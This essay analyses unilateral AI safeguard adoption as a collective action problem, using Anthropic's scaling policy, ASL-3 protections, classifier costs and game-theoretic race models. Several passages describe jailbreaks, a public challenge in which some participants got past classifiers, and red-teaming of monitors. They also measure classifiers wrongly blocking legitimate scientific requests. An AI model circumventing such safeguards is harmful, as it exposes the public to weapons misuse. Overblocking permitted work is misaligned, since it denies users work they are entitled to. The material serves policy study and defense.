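# Unilateral safeguard adoption as a collective action problem among AI developers

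## What a developer concedes, and what it then restricts

An AI developer adopts safeguards unilaterally when it restricts a model it considers potentially dangerous without any assurance that its competitors will do the same. The developer bears the burden of the restrictions, while most of any benefit goes to the public. That benefit may also be small if a competitor sells or gives away a similar model with fewer restrictions. Social scientists call this a collective action problem because everyone wants a result that no single party can secure alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses the same term to explain why the company, which makes the Claude models, stopped promising to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which cooperation is easier depends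 on what each stands to lose.

### Thresholds and frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it explained that the core of the original idea was the if-then commitment, under which a developer must bring in a stated, stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeds a stated level of ability (Anthropic, 2026).

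The "if" part is a capability threshold. The most important one here concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or deploy such a weapon. In Anthropic's scheme, the "then" part is an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models until May 2025, and the CBRN threshold triggers the stricter ASL-3.

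The developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own model has reached it. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that a leading company whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would modify the threshold or find some other way around it. Thezvi also predicts that a company would probably treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically had not.

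### Why "it can't do that" stops working

Below the threshold, a developer can simply argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks this inability argument into steps. A red team (testers who play the attacker) lists the ways someone could use the unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer than the real ones and chosen so that a model that fails them would also fail the real ones. The developer then shows that the model fails the proxy tasks even after being trained specifically to succeed at them. The argument holds only if that training brings out whatever ability the model has, the model stays incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

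If all of this holds, the developer needs no other protection against the threat. It could publish the model's weights (its numerical parameters) and the argument would still stand. That makes inability by far the cheapest defense, since the developer pays only for testing.

The argument fails once the model starts passing the proxy tasks, because the developer can no longer use failure as evidence of safety. But passing them does not prove that the model could help a novice build a weapon, since real weapons work involves materials, equipment and hands-on skill that a written test leaves out. Anthropic calls this position a "zone of ambiguity". By February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests also could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out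 more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

A developer that concedes a threshold may mean that its model has the ability, or only that it can't rule this out. The second claim is much weaker, but it has the same practical effect under a framework that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

A claim about control replaces the inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early arguments would rest on inability and that later ones would have to show that dangerous abilities "will not be used to cause unacceptable harm". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of the later kind, in which a system could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it from using the relevant capabilities. The argument holds only if nobody modifies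 the system to get around the restrictions and nobody steals the weights. The developer has to keep both conditions true for as long as the model exists, which is a continuing expense.

### The case of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made this move in May 2025. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN threshold to qualify for ASL-2, but it had improved on proxy tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided to prepare stricter protections for its next top model before it knew whether that model would need them.

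Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the CBRN proxy tasks, including some about acquiring viruses. Several outside red-teamers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 passed the threshold, but could not clearly rule it out. It released the model under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action" and kept the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model launched at the same time, stayed at ASL-2.

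Doubt was enough because of the rule then in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its abilities were sufficiently far from the threshold, or if they had passed it and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. A model near the threshold did not meet the first condition.

The decision had critics. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The May 2025 policy contained no public definition, although Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed that level. That same month, according to its change log, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. These points don't undo the precaution, but they do show that a company restricting itself voluntarily also sets the terms of the restriction.

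The concession has become firmer with later models. hugobowne's *CB Threat Models* summarizes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, as "threshold likely crossed" for helping non-experts produce known chemical or biological weapons.

### What ASL-3 required

ASL-3 combines a deployment standard, which covers what users can get out of the model, with a security standard, which covers theft of the weights.

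The deployment safeguards described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) targeted a narrow set of uses. The company was worried about someone with modest training who relies on the model for a weapons project, asking dozens of questions over weeks or months. It was not trying to suppress single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. The first classifiers covered only biological weapons. The existing ASL-2 protections, which include training the model to refuse harmful requests, continued to cover cyberattacks, fraud and every other kind of misuse.

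Refusals alone are weak, because users find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get the model to ignore its training. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work across nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. It put several further safeguards around the model:

- Classifiers, which are separate language models, read what goes in and what comes out and block harmful answers in real time. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable exchanges.
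- Slower and more accurate monitoring checks conversations afterwards. It can't stop an answer, but it can reveal a jailbreak that got through.
- Organizations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from some of the blocking. Anthropic checks who they are, how secure their systems are and whether they have followed its rules.
- Outsiders who report a universal jailbreak can earn between $1,500 and $26,000, and contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer. Anthropic can often adjust the classifiers to block a new one within one to ten days.

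The best numbers in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) on how well the safeguards work come from a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours each on average, and none took fewer than 33. Their jailbreaks tended to produce less detailed answers than a model without safeguards would give.

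That is decent evidence that classifiers make misuse slow and difficult, but weaker evidence about Opus 4 itself. The challenge tested an earlier system, on chemistry, and the version Anthropic deployed used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false positives (legitimate requests wrongly blocked). Anthropic acknowledged that these changes might make the deployed system less robust. So even within a single safeguard, the developer was already trading some protection for less inconvenience to paying users.

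The security half of the standard protects the model's weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere with no classifier or monitoring. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. A second person must approve any employee's access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to move such large files out unnoticed. About 5% of the company's staff worked in security or closely related jobs. The standard is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against governments that target the company specifically.

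### Three kinds of rival

How much any of this achieves depends on what else a customer, or a would-be attacker, can use.

Some rivals that have conceded the same threshold are closed developers, which keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can run the same kinds of safeguard as Anthropic. Anthropic reported in 2026 that other companies had introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. Two such companies differ in how strict they are, for example in how much each blocks and how carefully it vets the users it exempts.

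A closed developer that has not conceded that its model reached the threshold may have a weaker model, may have run easier tests, or may have read ambiguous results more generously. Outsiders cannot easily tell which. The developer has made no admission that would trigger stricter protections under its own policy, and it may offer little beyond ordinary refusals. But it still has the logs and the accounts, so it can later add a classifier to a model already on sale, ban a user, or withdraw the model. It can also hold back its next model. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

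Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or delay the release. It can also put classifiers on any copy it hosts itself. But once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor, patch or recall their copies, and anyone with modest skill can train the refusals away. A footnote to the ASL-3 standard acknowledges that the required red-teaming tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if a developer releases the weights.

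A developer that releases open weights largely cannot use the control argument, because it gives up control of the model on release. It can still argue that the model is incapable or, failing that, that the model adds little to what people already have. The latter argument becomes easier to make as capable open models accumulate.

### Absolute and marginal risk

That last argument rests on a distinction between two ways of counting. Absolute risk is the total risk of harm, either from one model or from all sources together. Marginal risk is what a model adds relative to some baseline, which in this debate is usually the models that rivals already offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 3% once a developer releases its model without safeguards:

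- No rival has a comparable model: the chance without this release is 1%, so the marginal risk is 2 percentage points.
- A rival already offers one without safeguards: the chance without this release is 2.9%, so the marginal risk is 0.1 points.

The world is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second even a perfect safeguard on this model would remove only 0.1 points. The rival can make the same calculation about its own model. Each can truthfully say that it adds almost nothing, although the two together account for 2 of the 3 points.

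How strict the requirement is depends largely on the baseline, which developers have some freedom to choose. Under the ASL-3 standard, the test was whether an attacker could get much more dangerous help from Claude than from "other available tools". If that means whatever is available today, the requirement loosens each time a rival releases something stronger. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report ruled out that reading by measuring harm against the tools that attackers had in 2023. With a fixed baseline, a developer can't use a rival's release to justify weaker safeguards, but the comparison doesn't measure whether its safeguards still prevent any attacks.

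Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to misuse its models, including research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026). A blocked user may switch to a different model, however, and so may a legitimate user who runs into the same safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The case for restricting alone depends on whether customers leave and whether the misusers stopped by the safeguards go elsewhere.

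## When restricting alone is a losing move

A developer deciding whether to restrict its model has to guess whether its rivals will do the same and how much it will lose if they don't. A simple example with invented numbers shows how these two guesses interact. Two developers, A and B, sell equally capable models, and each unrestricted model would account for half of the expected harm. Each developer decides once whether to restrict, without knowing the other's decision.

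Preventing all of the harm is worth 5 to each of the two developers. This counts only the developer's own stake, which might include its staff's consciences and its fear of what regulators would do after an attack. Restricting reduces a developer's payoff by 2. If it restricts alone, it also loses some customers, and x in profit, to its rival. If both restrict, customers can't switch to a less restricted product, so neither loses x. If neither restricts, each gets a payoff of 0.

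### If blocked misusers go to the rival

Suppose first that displacement is complete, so anyone A or B blocks gets the same help from the other developer. Harm then falls only if both restrict. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | −2 − x, x |
| A does not restrict | x, −2 − x | 0, 0 |

If both developers restrict, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. A developer that restricts alone still loses 2, loses a further x and prevents nothing, so it ends up at −2 − x while its rival gains x.

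If B leaves its model unrestricted, A does better by doing the same, since it gets 0 instead of −2 − x. If B restricts, A gets 3 by restricting and x by not restricting, so it does better by restricting as long as x is below 3. Under that condition, this is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to restrict if it expects the other to, and not otherwise. The stable outcomes are that both restrict or that neither does, since in either case neither developer would gain by changing course alone.

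When x is above 3, A would rather leave its model unrestricted and take B's customers. Each developer now does better without restrictions whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 3 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With x at 1, an agreement only requires each developer to believe that the other will keep its word, but with x at 4, each would break the agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

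### If blocked misusers give up

Now suppose there is no displacement, so people whom one developer blocks don't get help elsewhere. Each restriction then prevents half of the harm, which is worth 2.5 to each developer.

| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | 0.5 − x, 2.5 + x |
| A does not restrict | 2.5 + x, 0.5 − x | 0, 0 |

A developer that restricts alone gains 2.5 but gives up 2 and loses x. Its rival gains the same 2.5 without giving up the 2, plus the x that the developer lost.

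If B doesn't restrict, A gets 0.5 − x by restricting and 0 by not restricting. If B does restrict, A gets 3 by restricting and 2.5 + x by not restricting. When x is below 0.5, A should therefore restrict whatever B does, and needs no assurance. When x is above 0.5, A does better not restricting in either case. The developers are then back in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better unrestricted, although both would prefer the 3 they get when both restrict to the 0 they get when neither does.

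Customer switching discourages restriction in both tables, because a developer that restricts alone loses x and the one that holds out gains it. Displacement removes the reason to restrict alone, because the harm happens anyway, but it also removes much of the reason to free-ride. With no displacement, a developer that drops out of a joint restriction keeps half of the benefit, because its rival still restricts, and also wins customers. With full displacement, dropping out destroys the whole benefit, including the developer's own share. This is why an x of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma in the second table but only an assurance game in the first.

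Real cases probably lie somewhere in between, and the same arithmetic covers them:

| Share of blocked misuse that moves to the rival | Restricting pays even if the rival doesn't restrict | Restricting pays if the rival restricts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x below 0.5 | x below 0.5 |
| 10% | x below 0.25 | x below 0.75 |
| 20% | x below 0 | x below 1 |
| 50% | x below −0.75 | x below 1.75 |
| 100% | x below −2 | x below 3 |

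A negative x would mean that the restricted developer attracts customers. With these numbers, a developer that restricts alone gains nothing once displacement reaches 20%, even if it keeps every customer. If it valued preventing all the harm at 10 instead of 5, it would reach that point at 60% displacement, again assuming that it kept every customer.

According to the marginal-risk argument, safeguards achieve little while a rival offers a comparable model without them. This gives a developer no reason to remain unrestricted once its rival has restricted. In that situation, more displacement strengthens the case for restricting. How large x and displacement are in practice is an empirical question.

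### How much trust a developer needs

In an assurance game the choice comes down to how likely a developer thinks its rival is to restrict. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, set out the general condition. It is rational for a company to cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

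Here p is the probability that the other company cooperates. The payoffs are a if both cooperate, b for cooperating alone, c for defecting while the other cooperates, and d if both defect. With full displacement these are 3, −2 − x, x and 0, and the condition simplifies to p > (2 + x)/5. If no customers would leave (x = 0), a developer should restrict once it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so. This threshold rises to 60% when x is 1, 80% when x is 2, and 100% when x is 3. Above 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With no displacement, the condition doesn't depend on p, and restricting pays if x is below 0.5.

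Askell and colleagues draw five factors from the condition. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, would gain a lot from mutual cooperation, and would be hurt by mutual defection. They are also more likely to cooperate if they would lose little by cooperating alone ("low exposure") and gain little by exploiting a rival that cooperates ("low advantage"). Customer switching affects both exposure and advantage, so anything that keeps customers from leaving a restricted model reduces both.

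A collective action problem can be defined more broadly than the prisoner's dilemma, as a situation in which all the companies would be better off cooperating, but each believes that defecting serves it better given what it expects the others to do. This definition includes an assurance game between developers that distrust each other. Anthropic's description of its own position as a collective action problem could therefore refer to either game, and the two need different remedies.

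Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't find this plausible, but use it as a kind of worst case. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, while conceding that latecomers often do better. In their analysis, cooperating means developing responsibly in general, including testing, delaying a release or abandoning a project, and a company either cooperates or doesn't. Real safeguards, however, vary in strength. A developer can keep its classifiers but quietly set them to block less, and a rival may not be able to tell whether that counts as defecting.

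They also ask why companies in other industries where being first is an advantage, such as pharmaceuticals, don't cut safety to a minimum. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made those companies bear more of the cost of their own failures. These forces are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. This is especially serious for biological weapons, because most victims would have no connection to the developer, and a customer who wants help with spreadsheets has little reason to pay extra to protect them.

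### Many developers

Adding developers makes restricting alone less worthwhile in both games. With no displacement and n equally capable developers, each restriction prevents 1/n of the harm and is worth 5/n to the developer that adopts it. With two developers that is 2.5, more than the 2 a developer gives up by restricting, but with three it is only about 1.7. Restricting alone is then a loss even if no customers leave, although each of the three would get 3 if they all restricted.

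With full displacement, a single holdout can undo the effect of everyone else's restrictions. Suppose each developer thinks every other developer is 90% likely to restrict, independently, and that no customers would leave. With two developers, the chance that the other restricts is 90%, far above the 40% needed to make restricting worthwhile. With five, the chance that the other four all restrict is 66%, still enough. With ten, it is 39%, and restricting is no longer worthwhile, even though each developer is probably willing to restrict.

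Economists would call the reduction in harm a public good, because everyone benefits whether or not they helped to provide it. They had usually assumed that individual contributions to a public good add up, as safeguards do without displacement. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods follow other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Safeguards follow this rule under full displacement.

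Hirshleifer found that voluntary provision falls short by considerably less for weakest-link goods than for goods where contributions add up, even though each member can veto a weakest-link good. A member who slacks can't benefit from the others' extra effort, because its own slacking cancels it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) reports experiments in which people took turns contributing. The results strongly supported the prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule.

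This optimism depends on the members being alike. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, applies the same rules to computer security, where a system may be only as reliable as its least careful administrator. If members are identical, voluntary effort matches the socially best level regardless of the group's size. If their costs differ, the member with the highest cost relative to its benefit sets the level for everybody, and a larger group is more likely to include someone very reluctant. Among AI developers, that might be a company that doubts the danger or one whose business depends on releasing open-weight models. An open-weight holdout is a particular problem because it can't undo a release if it later changes its mind.

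Varian also considered what happens when one party moves first and the other can see what it did. Under the weakest-link rule, this selects the best of the stable outcomes. The same happens in the full-displacement table. If A restricts publicly and can't easily reverse its decision, B gets 3 by following and x by not following. When x is below 3, B follows, and A gets 3 instead of the −2 − x it feared. But when contributions add up, moving first never improves the outcome in Varian's analysis and can make it worse, because the first mover may leave the work to the other.

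So a lone restriction that does almost no direct good may still be worthwhile as a first step, because it gives rivals more reason to restrict too. The argument's weak point is its assumption that B cares about the harm as much as A does. If preventing all the harm were worth only 1 to B, B wouldn't give up 2 to do it, and A would have restricted for nothing.

### Racing to be first

The payoff tables leave out time, but a developer that spends longer on precautions may also fall behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

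A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the cut also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain and the added risk balance, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

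When the importance of skill (µ) and the enmity between teams (e) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both choose full safety. A higher µ also helps, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

Knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In the two-team race with µ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if everyone's capability is public. A team has reason to take less care over safety if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and can see a close rival.

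In the race model, as in the full-displacement table, a careful team that loses protects nobody, because only the winner's precautions count. But the race model fits safeguards against misuse only loosely. Developers sell competing products at the same time, and nothing in today's market ends the contest when one developer gets ahead. A classifier on a finished product also needn't slow research on the next one, except by using money and staff. The race model applies best to safeguards that delay a release.

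*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Having more firms shifts resources toward speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to be worse than not reaching it, because dropping out wouldn't protect them from a disaster that another firm caused. But in an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the researchers say that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

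The benefit of restricting alone depends on how much rivals slow down in response. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories that race spend 50% of their resources on research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory cuts its research to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that would come from a common rule holding every laboratory to the same level. These figures depend heavily on the model's risk assumptions, but it is plausible that rivals would follow only part of the way and that the laboratory that went first would make most of the sacrifice.

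### What the simple models leave out

In both the payoff tables and the 2013 race, developers cannot respond later to what a rival did. Real developers meet again with every new model, and this can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the full-displacement table with x at 4, a developer that breaks a joint restriction gets 4 once instead of 3, but if its rival then drops its own restrictions for good, the developer gets 0 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is better if the developer values each round more than a quarter as much as the one before. Askell and colleagues therefore think that one-shot games make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, but they caution that very rapid progress could make the contest resemble a single round again.

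Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work this out for two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and when the leading model gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

- At low risk, both firms race. They actually prefer racing to a joint slowdown, so they face no dilemma, though the public may.
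- At intermediate risk, both would prefer to slow down together, but racing is also stable. This is an assurance game.
- At high risk, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Even a small loss from slowing down alone can lead a developer to race. In one of their examples at intermediate risk, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows until the rival catches up, and 0.3448, about 1.5% more, if it races straight away. However, they assume that a disaster ends both firms' profits, which is a strong assumption for misuse. An attack planned with B's model might kill many people but leave A's business intact, which would weaken A's incentive to slow down.

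Repeated play also reverses the result about information. A firm that can hide its progress for long enough can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts, which at intermediate risk can make a joint slowdown impossible to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models. In the 2013 race, teams could use information only to decide how much to gamble, but here they can use it to punish cheating. Safeguards on a public model are probably easier to check than secret research because a rival can buy access and try forbidden requests, though it is harder to find out which customers have exemptions.

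People seem to base their choices on what their opponents do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it added to that player's risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and the odds nearly doubled in the fullest statistical models. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

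The findings about opponents and falling behind came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, so they need to be replicated. The volunteers were also risking their own winnings, not the safety of strangers. Still, the pattern is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone defects whatever the others do.

Reputation could change the sign of x. If enough customers prefer a developer that takes precautions, restricting brings in business, though under full displacement that business would have to be worth more than 2 for restricting alone to be a net gain. A good reputation might also help a developer recruit staff or win over regulators, which would reduce the net loss from restricting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can push firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back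 to learn from their rivals' experiments. A developer that would have waited anyway loses less by restricting.

Liability instead penalizes developers that don't restrict. Under full displacement, restricting would become a developer's best choice whatever its rival did only if the expected penalty for not restricting were more than 2 + x, or more than 6 when x is 4. Large penalties for a catastrophe are hard to make credible because a company can't pay more than it has, as Askell and colleagues point out.

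Varian shows that strict liability, which makes one party pay for the harm however careful it was, generally fails under the weakest-link rule, where everyone's effort is needed, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to make an effort of its own. A negligence rule does better because a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. The standard also gives everyone the same stable outcome to aim for, out of the many possible.

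An industry can set such a standard itself but may need someone to enforce it. Askell and colleagues compare the nuclear industry's inspection body with Responsible Care, a program run by American chemical companies. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose real sanctions.

The payoff tables also treat the two developers as equals. Suppose instead that A's model is much stronger and accounts for 4 of the 5 units of harm, and that blocked users can't get the same help from B. A now gains 4 by restricting and loses 2 + x, so it should restrict whenever x is below 2, whatever B does. B would lose 2 to prevent only 1 unit of harm, so it never restricts voluntarily. A therefore restricts while B free-rides. Varian finds the same pattern when contributions add up and one party has more to gain from them.

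A lead also allows more caution in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the teams' enmity, capped at full safety. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader may pause and let its rival catch up, but only if safety knowledge isn't too far behind. Otherwise the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

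A leader's freedom to restrict alone therefore lasts only as long as its lead. Once B's model can do what A's can, the people A blocks can use B's instead, and A faces the choice in the first table.

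## What safeguards cost the developer that adopts them

In the payoff tables, restricting has a fixed cost of 2, and x is the separate cost of losing customers. Real safeguards have several costs, and different people bear them.

| Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Extra computation | The developer, or every customer if it raises prices |
| Later release | The developer and everyone waiting for the model |
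| Staff time | The developer |
| Stored data | Every business customer |
| False positives | Mostly people whose legitimate work resembles misuse |
| Lost uses | Security researchers, biologists and people who build AI models |
| Identity checks | Professionals who apply for fuller access, and the staff who vet them |

Computation and staff time are part of the fixed cost, because the developer pays for them whatever its rivals do. False positives and lost uses mostly add to x, since a customer who can't get an answer has a reason to try a rival.

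### Extra computation

Running classifiers alongside every conversation takes computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an early set of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a random sample of real requests. The set guarded against chemical weapons questions with two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the answer. The second scored the answer as the model wrote it, so users didn't have to wait for a check on the finished text.

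A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut this cost sharply in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system screens every exchange with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic on to a full classifier. It needs 3.5% of the computation that their version of the older design used. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra cost at roughly 1% for the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. At that rate, the classifiers would add about $10,000 to every $1 million spent on running a model, down from $237,000.

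A rival without classifiers could use a 24% cost advantage to undercut the only developer using them, but a 1% advantage would hardly matter. Anthropic has also published the design, so rivals can adopt it without having to invent their own. However, the 1% figure covers only classifiers for CBRN weapons. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 have classifiers for several more subjects, so their overhead is probably higher.

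### Wrongful refusals

Sharma and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from Claude.ai's free and paying users. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to give a precise rate.

The false-positive rate also depends on what the developer forbids. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a different set of rules from an earlier red-teaming exercise, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

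Cunningham and colleagues tested their system in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers judge live traffic without blocking anything. Between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but the two tests aren't directly comparable because the 2025 test sampled whole conversations and the later one counted queries. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so on that comparison refusals fell by a little under a third. Protection improved more, with red-teamers finding serious weaknesses in the new system at about a quarter of the earlier rate.

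These averages combine users who are affected very differently. On 1,000 chemistry conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase for general traffic. On chemistry test questions, the classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of those from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those from GPQA, which contains much harder questions written by experts. A working chemist's questions are probably more like those in GPQA.

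Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless scientific requests at the same level of protection, so a developer can spend more on computation to reduce false alarms for its scientific users. Spending less may increase them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe that keeps their system's costs low flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

### The same error rate, spread out or concentrated

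An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who gets the false positives. A developer has 100,000 customers who all pay the same and each send 100 requests a month. Its classifier wrongly blocks 1% of all requests, or 100,000 a month. A customer leaves if more than 10 of its 100 requests fail.

| | Spread evenly | All in one profession |
|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | 100,000 | 2,000 |
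| Wrongful blocks per affected customer | 1 in 100 | 50 in 100 |
| Customers who leave | 0 | 2,000 |
| Revenue lost | 0% | 2% |

The difference comes from the assumption that customers tolerate a few failures. If every wrongful block lost the developer the same amount of business, the two patterns would be equally expensive. Some tolerance is realistic. Someone who loses one answer a month can rephrase the question or do without, but a chemist who loses half of their answers can't rely on the product for work. The loss could also be larger than 2%, reaching almost 6% if each member of the profession paid three times as much as other customers. A company might also move all its staff to a rival because its few researchers can't work.

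Spreading errors evenly drives away fewer users only while the error rate is low. In this example, everyone would leave at a rate of 11%. Blocks are also more likely to interrupt long automated tasks than single questions. If an AI agent makes 100 requests to finish a job and any block stops it, a 1% rate would interrupt 63% of jobs, assuming that blocks fall at random. Even a rate of 0.05% would interrupt about 5%. An equally accurate classifier can therefore look far worse when its rate is measured per session rather than per query.

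### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic applied much broader restrictions when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, with some safeguards removed. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

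In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. When a business connects its own software to the model, flagged requests are blocked by default and the business is given a reason. According to Anthropic's system card, these businesses can write their own fallback or switch on an automatic one, so they take on some of the work of dealing with the safeguards.

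At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to stop, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which counted queries rather than sessions and covered a much narrower range of subjects.

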